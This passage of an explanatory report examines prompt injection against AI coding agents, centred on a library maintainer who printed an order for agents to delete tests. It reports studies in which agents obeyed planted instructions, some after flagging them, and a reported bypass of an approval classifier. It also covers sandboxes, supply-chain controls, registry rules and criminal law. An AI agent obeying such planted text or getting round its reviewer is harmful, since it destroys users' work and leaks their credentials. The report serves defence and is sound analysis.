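Some web pages also contain instructions that more closely resemble jqwik's. Khodayari and colleagues found 157 instructions on 24 sites that tried to make the model issue commands, including destructive ones that would delete database tables or erase a computer's files. An agent that only summarizes pages cannot run these commands, but one with access to a terminal might.

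The researchers asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different planted instructions, with each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. Small models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

The page's format mattered as much as the model. When the researchers reduced a page to plain text, the models obeyed the planted instructions 3.9% of the time overall, and small models 8% of the time. With the HTML intact, the overall rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the HTML shows which text was hidden. Part of that drop is misleading, because many of the pages with full HTML were too long for some models, which failed to produce any summary.

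This result is relevant to coding agents because they normally receive test output as plain text, so a planted sentence in a log has no surrounding HTML to reveal it. But an instruction to delete code looks out of place in a test report, and the web test did not measure whether models would notice that.

Six times, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it. An agent that warns the user about an instruction may therefore still have changed the user's files.

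### Why did earlier tests find much higher rates?

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 314 instructions in rule files, which tell a coding agent how to write code for a project. Each instruction was meant to make the agent run an unauthorized command. When they asked the agent to reorganize the project's code according to those rules, the attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time against two popular coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

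| | Liu and colleagues | Khodayari and colleagues | Nakibly and Babo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the planted text | Researchers | People who run or post on websites | GitHub users |
| Where the model found it | A file of rules for the agent | A web page to summarize | An issue or pull request |
| What the model could do | Run real commands without approval | Write a summary | Ask for actions that nobody carried out |
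| How often models obeyed | 41% to 84% | 0.6% to 4.2%, depending on the type of model | 0% for four models, 19% for one |

Where the text appears probably explains much of the gap. An agent is supposed to follow a rule file, and in the main test the user had told it to. It has much less reason to follow an order in a stranger's bug report. Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with requests that did not mention the rules, and the attacks succeeded at least as often. But the agents still found and read the rule file, which is where a project keeps instructions for them.

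The researchers had also written their text to persuade. With the same 20 commands, the number of successes ranged from none to 19 depending on the wording. Many real attackers on GitHub had put in less effort, although a few had studied their target closely. A test with carefully written attacks estimates how much damage a capable attacker could do, while one with real attacks gives a better idea of what an agent is likely to encounter today.

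Liu and colleagues also tested older models, all from 2025 (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor's automatic choice of model). They turned off the approval step, so nobody could stop a suspicious command. They also used a broader definition of success, counting any command that partly matched the intended one. This probably made only a modest difference, because about 90% of the successful attacks in a sample they checked by hand had been carried out in full.

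How an agent responds to an attack depends on the product as well as the model. In the same project, attacks on Claude 4 succeeded 69% of the time in Cursor and 52% in Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 77% and 41%.

These rates no longer describe current agents, but carefully designed attacks can still work on newer ones. In 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that material planted in a software library could lead current versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run malicious code while checking the library for security problems.

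### What model makers report

Anthropic publishes prompt injection test results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Results for the same model can vary widely depending on how many attempts the attacker gets and what the model is doing.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model succeeded more often when attackers had more attempts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in a hundred would almost always have succeeded. The 63% rate suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently and was much weaker against others.

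How often an agent obeys planted instructions also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

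Agents resist attacks better in more recent results. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June system card for Claude Fable 5, reports a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attackers could adapt their approach and had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic describes the two models' resistance to attacks as broadly comparable, which is consistent with these figures because the fivefold drop amounts to less than two percentage points.

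Opus 5 followed in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. None succeeded in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

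Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but it has also published unflattering figures, and Gray Swan is an outside company. The improvement is also consistent with the replay, in which none of the three Claude models obeyed an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna's result matters because people also use models other than the strongest ones.

None of these rates can simply be applied to a trap in a popular package, where many agents read the same words. The 0.41% rate is an average over many different attacks. It would mean about 41 affected users if 10,000 agents read a planted order, but a particular order could succeed far more or far less often against a particular agent. Khan's attack on Cline's bug-sorting agent never failed in his tests, although the agent ran Opus 4.5, which had resisted more than 95% of single attempts in Gray Swan's test. To learn how dangerous jqwik's original message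 was, someone would have to test it repeatedly on the agents that jqwik's users were running in May 2026.

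## What do sandboxes and installation controls prevent?

Users can limit the damage from planted instructions without knowing how often their agent would obey them. Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source environment for running coding agents, on the assumption that the agent, any instructions it picks up and the code it writes may all be hostile. They trust only the host computer, its operating system and the safeguards that run outside the agent's reach. Sandboxes like this also restrain planted code, because their limits apply to every program that runs inside them.

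Sandboxes limit what a running program can do. Installation controls act earlier, by restricting which packages are installed and when their code first runs.

### File limits and network limits

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, credentials and network addresses a program can reach. File limits keep a program from damaging the rest of the computer, and network limits keep it from sending data out or fetching malware. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that an agent needs both. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and without file limits it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

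The main products have different defaults, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and GitHub:

| Product | Default file limits on commands | Default network access | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None, because the sandbox is off | Unrestricted by the sandbox | October 2026 |
| Codex on the user's computer | Writes only to the project and temporary folders | Off | June 2026 |
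| Cursor | Writes only to the project and temporary folders | Off | July 2026 |
| Copilot cloud agent | Runs on GitHub's servers, away from the user's files | GitHub, public package registries and similar sources | August 2026 |

A sandbox may offer only partial protection. When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, commands can write only to the project and a temporary folder, but they can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. The limits apply to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to Claude's own file-editing tools or to hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. The sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

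A coding agent needs some network access to fetch packages. Codex asks before running a command that needs the network. Copilot's firewall allows the public registries by default, which is convenient but lets the agent install anything published there. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

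Network limits also depend on how trustworthy the permitted destinations are. Claude Code's sandbox checks the name of the site a program contacts and normally doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns against allowing broad domains such as github.com. The Nx malware uploaded what it stole to GitHub, which many developers would allow.

Sandboxes cause enough trouble that some people turn them off. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. The blogger DeepakNess switched on the terminal sandbox in Google's Antigravity, which was off by default at the time, but soon disabled it because it repeatedly prompted him to run the same repair command.

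### Withheld credentials and disposable machines

Credentials are safest where a program can't read them. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to name the files and settings themselves. They can then block access or use what Anthropic calls masking. With masking, a command receives a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential in requests to approved sites. A tool can still log in, but a package that copies the placeholder can't use it elsewhere.

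Terok's credential vault works similarly. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent needs a key to contact the company that runs its model, and that a compromised agent could leak this key too, so the key must stay hidden from the software that uses it. They cite a March 2026 attack on the Python package LiteLLM that tried to steal such keys.

In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, a setup phase installs the project's dependencies with access to the network and to any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent is offline by default. Removing the secrets keeps them from the agent and the code it runs later, but not from packages that run code during setup.

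A disposable machine is a container or virtual machine that holds little besides the project and can be deleted afterwards. Deleting it removes any hidden program or altered setting that an attacker left behind. Terok creates a new container for each task. Vyskočil and colleagues at first expected the container to be enough, then realised they also needed the vault, a firewall for outgoing connections and what they call a git gateway.

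Terok's gateway gives the agent its own copy of the project's repository. The agent can change this copy freely, and a person checks the changes before passing them on to the real repository. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this checking is a burden, and that it is hard if the agent has tried to hide something. They present Terok as a design and don't measure how many attacks it stops.

### Human approval and automatic review

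Approval prompts are meant to stop an agent from acting until a person has checked its next command. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that careful checking would work, but say it would take constant attention and remove most of the benefit of using an agent. They also consider lists of forbidden commands insecure, because an agent can often achieve the same result in another way.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of approval prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Overall, 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw the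 prompt early in the session and about 5% among those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. But that doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, became the default for most individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. Its classifier, a second model, blocked 89% of the commands that the testers had seen. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in requests sent by Claude Code itself, the classifier receives the user's messages and most proposed actions but not command output. A sentence in a test log therefore can't reach the classifier directly, though it might still influence the agent whose actions the classifier reviews. A separate check scans command output and warns the agent about anything that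 looks like a planted instruction.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without any safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models were already resisting nearly all of them. Automatic review reduced the success rate more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 19% to 5.8%, though OpenAI has since changed its reviewer.

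Automatic reviewers can catch only the actions they are given to check. Codex's reviewer checks actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, but not ordinary work inside the project. Claude Code similarly lets the agent edit most project files without review by its classifier. Cursor made automatic review its default in June 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) reports that Cursor's documentation describes the classifier as a best-effort guardrail, not a hard security boundary.

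Weeks after Anthropic published its figures, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with Rehberger that anyone who might attract an attacker should isolate their agents. The advice is to run unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, restrict and monitor what they do, and give them no access to home directories, SSH keys or cloud credentials. Automatic review is still better than having a person approve actions without paying attention, but an agent that works overnight needs limits that don't depend on the judgement of a person or a model.

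### Lockfiles, private registries and install scripts

A sandbox takes effect when a package is already on the machine. It is hard to know how many packages agents install, but *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports an estimate from the company Bloom Security that agents install about 70 a month on a typical computer in the large companies Bloom studied, and nearly 350 on some developers' machines. Those figures exclude the dependencies that each package brings in. Bloom sells protection against this problem, but even a much lower number would be too many for a person to inspect one by one, so default settings matter a great deal.

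A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. The lockfile prevents a new release from being installed unnoticed, and the hash reveals whether somebody has changed an existing one. Package managers respond differently to a hash mismatch. Kochan's *pnpm 11.4* reports that the JavaScript package manager pnpm used to log the mismatch during an ordinary installation and then accept the new contents, but since version 11.4 it stops the installation.

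Lockfiles only postpone the question of trust until the next update, such as the one that brought Batllet jqwik 1.10.0.

Private-registry settings prevent dependency confusion by tying a company's package names to its own registry, so the package manager never uses a public package with the same name. An agent could bypass this protection by installing from another source when the private registry returns an error. Claude Code's auto mode blocks installations that use a public registry instead of the company's own, provided the user or an administrator has specified the private registry. Copilot's administrators can turn off the default list of public sources and allow only their own registry.

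Some dependencies come from a git repository or a web address instead of a registry. GitHub explains that npm has blocked these by default since version 12, and pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes a similar default for indirect dependencies.

pnpm stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default eighteen months before npm 12 did, according to the blogger Robert. In npm, a project can store its approval of a particular script with its code. npm's block extends to packages that have no install script but need npm to compile something, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) warned, so some legitimate projects will fail to build until somebody approves those packages.

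This default would have stopped the Nx malware but not jqwik's message or the false torchtriton, neither of which relied on an install script.

### Waiting periods

Dependabot waits three days before proposing an update to a new release, but this delay doesn't apply to packages that a developer or an agent installs directly. Some package managers can impose a waiting period on those installs. pnpm has required one day by default since version 11, released in April 2026. mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* lists equivalent settings for npm and Yarn. npm added its setting in February 2026 but leaves it off by default.

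Both pnpm and mcollina justify the delay by arguing that people usually discover malicious releases within hours. The incidents above mostly support this. The malicious releases of Nx, Cline and node-ipc were each available for less than a day, so a one-day wait would have kept them out. It would not have kept out jqwik 1.10.0, which was two days old when Batllet reported it. However, these incidents include only traps that somebody noticed, and any that remain undiscovered would weaken the argument.

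Socket reports the objection that a sophisticated attacker can wait out any delay before installation. Another worry is that if everyone delays installing new releases, nobody will discover the problem. This is less serious for ordinary malware, because security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear, than for something like jqwik's message, which gave a scanner almost nothing to detect.

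The delay can also break builds. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a build that failed in July 2026 because its version of caniuse-lite, an indirect dependency updated almost daily, was less than five hours old. Delaying a security fix could be worse than a failed build, so Dependabot exempts such fixes and pnpm lets users exempt packages they trust.

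### Provenance and trusted publishing

Provenance records a package's source and build process, and trusted publishing lets projects publish without storing tokens like the one an intruder used against Cline. Around January 2027, GitHub plans to stop npm tokens that bypass two-step login from publishing directly and allow them only to submit releases for a person to approve.

Provenance and trusted publishing show where a release came from, but not whether it is safe. On 1 June 2026, somebody published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with the Miasma worm inside. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages carried valid provenance and that npm's trusted publishing accepted them. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes another case in August, in which a compromised package with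 valid npm provenance stole cloud credentials and spread copies of itself to three registries.

npm's trusted publishing recognised a project's repository by its name, which can change hands, instead of its permanent identification number. According to Adebayo, Bloom Security found that this flaw left more than 1,500 packages open to attack, with over 10 million combined downloads. GitHub fixed it on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

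Fixing every such flaw wouldn't have helped with jqwik, because Link was the rightful maintainer and would have passed all of these checks. Jeff Williams told ReversingLabs that trusted publishing is the biggest win among GitHub's recent changes, but that the changes can't deal with malicious insiders.

Batllet took the package apart partly because he feared that an intruder had tampered with it. A signed provenance record might have let him check that sooner. Knowing who sabotaged a package helps in deciding what to do next, but by then the package is already installed.

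### Four cases against the controls

The table compares these controls in four situations. The first is jqwik's original line, an instruction for agents to delete tests. The second is an update that overwrites files when a program loads it, as node-ipc's did. The third is a hijacked package that steals credentials through an install script, as the Nx packages did. The fourth is a public package that replaces a company's private one and steals credentials when a program loads it, as the fake torchtriton did.

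| Control | jqwik's line | File wiper | Credential thief | Confused package name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File limits | Protect other files, not the project | Protect other files, not the project | Help if they also restrict reading | Help if they also restrict reading |
| Network limits | No help | Not reliable | Block unapproved destinations | Block unapproved destinations |
| Withheld credentials | No help | No help | Protect whatever is withheld | Protect whatever is withheld |
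| Disposable machine with a copy of the project | Protects the original until somebody accepts the changes | Protects the original | Protects secrets kept outside it | Protects secrets kept outside it |
| Approval or classifier | May catch the deletion | Unlikely to help, as the command looks routine | Unlikely to help | May catch a switch to a public registry |
| Lockfile | Helps until the next update | Helps until the next update | Helps until the next update | Helps until the next update |
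| Private-registry settings | No help | No help | No help | Prevent it |
| Install scripts off | No help | No help | Prevents it | No help |
| One-day wait | Too short | Long enough for node-ipc | Long enough for Nx | Too short for torchtriton, which lasted about five days |
| Provenance | No help | No help if the maintainer did it | Helps if the thief bypassed the usual build | Helps only if somebody checks the source |
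| Version control and review | Can restore saved work | Can restore saved work if a copy is elsewhere | No help | No help |

Sandboxes are best at preventing credential theft. An agent seldom needs to read its user's SSH keys to fix a test, so withholding them rarely interferes with its work. Version control can't undo the theft, because reverting files doesn't make a stolen secret private again.

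A coding agent has to change the project to do its job, so a sandbox must allow the access that jqwik's instruction required. Docker's *Default security posture* describes sandboxes for agents that block nearly all network traffic unless a rule allows it, but by default connect the agent directly to the user's project folder. If the agent deletes files there, they are immediately deleted from the user's computer.

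Snyk recommended restricting write access while dependencies install and tests run. That would protect the project from a file wiper that starts during the tests. It wouldn't be enough against the line jqwik prints in the test output, because the agent reads that output after the tests finish, when it needs write access again to edit files.

### What protects the project

The project's main protection is a saved version that the agent can't destroy. OpenAI advises users to save all their changes in version control before giving the agent a task and to commit often during it. When Codex starts in a folder without version control, it recommends giving the agent read-only access.

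Git keeps a project's saved history in a folder called .git inside the project, so that history also needs protection. Codex's default sandbox makes the whole folder read-only. Claude Code's sandbox, when it is on, protects the hooks and configuration in an ordinary project's .git folder but leaves the rest writable, because the agent needs to write there to save its own commits. A copy on a server such as GitHub is therefore a useful backup, provided the agent can't overwrite it too. Claude Code's classifier blocks force pushes, which can replace the history on a server, unless the user has specifically approved one.

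Uncommitted work is the most exposed. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks for them and passes the result to the classifier, which blocks several such commands by default. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on a model's decision, which committing the work beforehand avoids.

Version control only restores what somebody notices is missing, so a person also has to review the changes. This is less work than approving each command, because the reviewer can look at the combined result of a whole task. In Anthropic's figures, people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention when they have something larger to judge. Some plans are surely rejected over taste rather than safety, but the rejections show that people are reading them.

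Deleted tests are among the easier problems to spot in a review because every removed line appears in the list of changes. But Docker warns that the list leaves out changes to Git hooks, small programs that Git runs automatically, so users should check these separately before running anything the agent has modified.

A reviewer reading the changes might also miss that an agent had followed the instruction in jqwik 1.10.1 to ignore the test results. A project can guard against this by rerunning the tests on a CI server and accepting the changes only if the tests pass.

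## What do registry rules and the law say about planted traps?

Sandboxes limit what a trap can do to one user. A registry can remove the trap for everyone if its terms cover traps that consist of printed text, and a court can punish whoever planted it if the law does. Maven Central's terms would have allowed it to remove jqwik 1.10.0, but there is no record that it took any action. Criminal laws in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom could plausibly cover a printed instruction to delete files, but no court is known to have ruled on any protestware.

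### How npm's rules followed the incidents

npm's publishers could once withdraw their packages whenever they liked. A week after Koçulu withdrew left-pad in 2016, npm apologised and changed the rule. Publishers could still withdraw a version freely in its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if the removal broke other people's installations. If every version of a package disappeared, npm would put a placeholder under its name so that a squatter could not take it.

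Package withdrawal then became npm's most common support request, so npm (2020) let publishers withdraw older packages themselves under certain conditions. npm's rules now let publishers withdraw a new package within 72 hours of publication if no other public package depends on it. An older package must meet the same dependency condition, have a single owner, and have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. left-pad would not qualify because other packages depended on it.

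These limits stop a maintainer from removing a package, but not from publishing a bad new version, as Squires did with faker and colors in 2022. On 6 January, the day after he emptied faker, he wrote on Twitter that npm had restored an earlier version and that GitHub, which owns npm, had suspended his account. The suspension evidently didn't cover everything, since he released the broken version of colors two days later.

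GitHub issued a security advisory for node-ipc that rated the destructive releases critical. People, and the tools that scan their projects, use advisories to identify which versions to avoid.

Since July 2026, npm has also automatically scanned new packages before anyone can install them, which typically delays a release by about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). npm can then publish the package, hold it for manual review or block it, and publishers may be able to appeal. The scans should catch some file wipers, but the announcement doesn't mention text aimed at AI agents.

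### Do the terms cover text as well as code?

None of the rules on harmful content at npm, GitHub, PyPI and Maven Central mentions prompt injection, but the rules do cover more than malicious code.

The npm terms prohibit "malicious computer code", such as viruses, back doors and spyware. An order to an agent written in English doesn't fit that description well. But the terms also prohibit content that is "illegal, offensive, or otherwise harmful", and they apply to anything a publisher submits, including a README. npm has no specific rule about orders to agents, but it already restricts what packages print by banning advertisements that appear when somebody installs or runs them.

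GitHub prohibits using its platform to directly support unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", which include data loss. This rule applies to source code on GitHub, such as jqwik's. It covers attacks based on their effect rather than their form, so a sentence of plain text could break it. However, the attack must be unlawful, so whether a planted trap breaks the rule depends on criminal law.

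PyPI based its policy on GitHub's and uses the same test, but it is stricter about research. GitHub lets people post exploits for study on its main site. PyPI doesn't, because people use it to install and run code. GitHub takes the same view of npm, so a maintainer couldn't excuse a working trap on either registry by calling it an experiment.

Since 28 July 2026, npm has had a separate procedure for security tools that resemble malware, which requires publishers to declare them and include a file explaining their legitimate use. A package that tests whether agents resist planted instructions might qualify, and Batllet first thought Link was doing something close to this. Content that exists primarily to cause harm remains forbidden, whatever its publisher declares. jqwik would be hard to classify, because the library exists to test software and only a few lines of it were a trap.

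PyPI also bans obfuscation that hides what a package does. A reviewer could decide either way on whether this rule covers jqwik, because its source code was readable but the program erased its message from terminals. PyPI's broader ban on activity that significantly harms other users would be easier to apply.

jqwik was on Maven Central, so the terms of Sonatype, the company that runs it, matter most here. Sonatype's *Producer Terms*, last updated two months before jqwik 1.10.0, require publishers to make reasonable efforts to keep harmful material out of their packages. They let Sonatype remove anything "otherwise harmful to users". The companion terms in Sonatype's *Overview of Central Repository for Users* define material to include documentation, data and any other content, so a sentence inside a package counts.

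| Service | Rule most likely to cover a printed order to delete files | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Ban on "otherwise harmful" content | Block or delete a package, suspend the account |
| GitHub | Ban on supporting unlawful attacks that cause data loss | Restrict access to the content or remove it |
| PyPI | The same ban, plus one on significantly harming other users | Quarantine or remove a project, suspend or close the account |
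| Maven Central | Ban on material harmful to users | Remove a package, withdraw the right to publish |

Sonatype and npm each decide what counts as harmful on their registries. Sonatype has reserved the right to delete material for any reason or none, and npm describes its decisions as judgment calls. Both can therefore act against planted text, but a maintainer can't tell in advance what they will consider harmful.

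### Removal, quarantine and warnings

Deleting a package is drastic, as left-pad showed, so registries have developed milder measures. PyPI's administrators once had little choice but to delete a suspicious project, which was very hard to reverse. *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes PyPI's alternative, which hides a project from package managers and stops its owner from changing it, but lets an administrator restore it. Between August and December 2024, PyPI quarantined about 140 projects. It restored only one, after the owner fixed code that violated the rule on obfuscation.

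Quarantine suits packages that are malicious from the start. At that time it applied to a whole project, so using it on a library like jqwik would have cut off access to the good versions as well as the bad one. PyPI considered harmful releases in established projects rare and postponed dealing with them. Such releases include every case in which a maintainer sabotages a project by publishing a bad new version.

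On PyPI, "yanking" marks a single release as one to avoid but leaves it installable. npm's nearest equivalent is deprecation, which shows a warning to anyone who downloads the package. The publisher normally writes that warning, so deprecation is little help when the publisher doesn't want to warn users.

### What did Maven Central do about jqwik 1.10.0?

There is no record of Sonatype removing version 1.10.0, attaching a warning to it or acting against Link's account. On 17 October 2026, MvnRepository, an independent index of Java packages, still listed the version and showed no vulnerability for it. The listing doesn't prove that the file could still be downloaded, but nobody has reported that it was unavailable.

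Leaving it in place would match Sonatype's usual practice. Its *Immutability of Published Components* states that Maven Central does not remove or modify packages once they are public, because developers expect a build that works today to work the same way tomorrow. A publisher who finds a mistake should release a corrected version, which is roughly what Link did with 1.10.1.

In 2019 Sonatype wrote that it would consider removing packages only for infringement of intellectual property or "clearly malicious code". It was explaining why it had to take down packages after a copyright complaint from the search company Elasticsearch. Its current terms are broader because they refer to harm to users. They allowed Sonatype to remove jqwik 1.10.0 but didn't require it to.

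The usual argument against removal is fairly weak in this case. MvnRepository counted only two published packages that used 1.10.0, and a replacement without the deletion instruction came out within days. Private projects don't appear in that count, so removal could still have broken some builds, but the developers would also have learned that something was wrong with the version.

Sonatype has since drafted a policy that would let it approve emergency fixes under an existing project's name, intended for serious vulnerabilities where the original maintainer is unavailable or too slow. Link was available and had made the change on purpose, so it is unclear whether the policy would have applied. Snyk lists how registries should treat hostile content in a legitimate release as an open question.

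### Is a deliberate trap a vulnerability?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known security flaw a number. Many scanning tools check a project's dependencies against such catalogues and warn its developers about any match. If jqwik 1.10.0 has no entry, those checks won't flag it.

Snyk explains that jqwik doesn't fit the CVE criteria cleanly because its maintainer intended the behaviour. The CVE catalogue is mainly for defects, such as a missing check that lets an attacker in. A deliberately planted trap isn't a defect of this kind, and it may give an outside attacker nothing to exploit.

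node-ipc's file-wiping code was also deliberate, yet it received the number CVE-2022-23812, and the endless loop in colors has an entry too, so intent can't be the whole explanation. A more important difference is that node-ipc did its damage by itself, while jqwik's message needed an agent to obey it, so the flaw is arguably in the agent. An entry for a vulnerable agent would need evidence that a particular product had obeyed the message, and nobody has published any.

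The practical argument for listing jqwik anyway is that developers need to know which version to avoid, and it matters little to them whether the fault is recorded as the library's or the agent's. The Open Source Security Foundation's database of malicious packages, whose entries start with "MAL" rather than "CVE", might suit this purpose better. OSV's *MAL-2026-10116* (2026), for example, covers an npm package that fetched code from a website and ran it. An entry there wouldn't have to present sabotage as an accidental defect, but somebody would still have to decide that a useful testing library belongs in a list of malware.

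### Which criminal laws could apply?

No prosecution or lawsuit over colors, node-ipc or jqwik is publicly known, and lawyers have published little about protestware, so the best guide is the wording of the statutes. That wording shows which facts would matter, but not whether Link committed an offence, because no court has examined his intentions or heard his defence.

The offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that comes closest to covering planted traps is section 1030(a)(5)(A). *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), a set of course notes, lists it under causing damage. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Almost any computer connected to the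 internet counts as protected.

Germany's Criminal Code has two relevant offences. Section 303a covers unlawfully deleting, suppressing or altering data, or making it unusable, and carries a maximum sentence of two years. Section 303b, on computer sabotage, applies when such an act seriously disrupts data processing of substantial importance to someone else. The maximum is three years, or five if a business or public authority depends on the processing.

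Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is worded more broadly. It covers an unauthorised act in relation to a computer if the person knows the act is unauthorised and intends to impair a computer or program, hinder access to data or make data unreliable. Recklessness about causing any of these effects is enough in place of intent.

| | CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | German Criminal Code, section 303a | Computer Misuse Act, section 3 |
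|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intent to cause damage | Intent, which includes accepting a risk of data loss | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness about the harm |
| Must damage occur? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is an attempt punishable? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the full offence needs no damage |

### Intent and causation

A printed order to delete files is good evidence that its author wanted files deleted. The author could reply that the line was a gesture and that he expected any sensible agent to refuse. If a court believed him, the American charge would probably fail, since it requires intent to cause damage. Under German law, it is enough that the author thought deletion possible and accepted it. In the UK, a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless.

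Link's words could support either side. He called the message "openly communicated resistance", which suggests a protest rather than a plan to destroy anything. But he also wrote that he wanted to discourage agents from using jqwik, and the threat of losing work could serve that purpose.

Link objected to agents, but, as Batllet pointed out, their users would have suffered the loss. An author who wants an agent to delete tests therefore wants somebody's data deleted, even if he bears no ill will towards that person.

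Causation is harder to establish than with node-ipc, because jqwik's message could have caused a loss only if an agent acted on it. A defence lawyer could argue that the agent's decision, or the user's carelessness, was the real cause.

There are good replies to this. The American statute covers "information" and "command" as well as code, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that an English sentence is a program. The British Act treats causing an act to be done as doing it. An agent that deleted the tests would have followed the sentence exactly, so it would be hard to call the result unforeseeable.

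A court could ask whether a person who obeyed the order was responsible, but a model isn't a legal person and can't be guilty. A German court could therefore treat the model as a tool, like an ordinary program that somebody had tricked into deleting files. The comparison is imperfect because agents are less predictable than ordinary programs, and the same sentence may have no effect on one agent and a large effect on another. No court is known to have decided how much this difference matters.

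Courts have dealt with destructive code that does damage without an AI model following instructions. In 2025 a US jury convicted Davis Lu, a former software developer at the manufacturer Eaton, of intentionally damaging protected computers. His code locked colleagues out when the company disabled his account. The case resembles node-ipc more than jqwik, but Lu sabotaged his employer's systems rather than a package that strangers had chosen to install.

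### Authorisation

Somebody who installs a testing library such as jqwik agrees to run tests, but not to have them deleted. Letting an agent delete files gives it permission to do so for the user's purposes, not the maintainer's. A maintainer can still argue that users consented by running jqwik and allowing their agents to delete files. The Computer Misuse Act supports the narrower reading of consent, because its test is whether a person entitled to decide about the computer consented to the act.

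The American law is less clear. *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, criticises the CFAA for not explaining what "without authorization" means and notes that courts have disagreed about what conduct it covers. Much of that dispute concerns access, as in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where the Supreme Court considered when somebody exceeds the access they have been given. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) instead requires that the *damage* be unauthorised, so a maintainer with every right to publish the package could still commit the offence.

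Whether disclosure would help a maintainer depends on what the maintainer disclosed. If the release notes had warned clearly that jqwik would tell agents to delete tests, a user who read them and ran an agent anyway might be said to have accepted the risk. A note that only discouraged the use of coding agents would not have the same effect, because breaking a maintainer's rule is not consent to losing one's files. Link later quoted the full instruction in the documentation, but that came too late to establish consent from people who had already run the release.

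### Attempt

Nobody has shown that jqwik's message made an agent delete anything, so a charge of attempt could matter more than a charge for the completed offence. The CFAA and both German sections punish attempts. A prosecutor in either country would still have to prove intent, but the author wouldn't automatically be cleared even if every agent refused to follow the message.

Prosecutors could bring a charge under British law without alleging an attempt, because section 3 doesn't require damage. They would still have to show that an unauthorised act had taken place. If no agent obeyed, a program the user had chosen to run merely printed a sentence. A court might find that too little, or it might decide that printing an order to destroy data was itself unauthorised.

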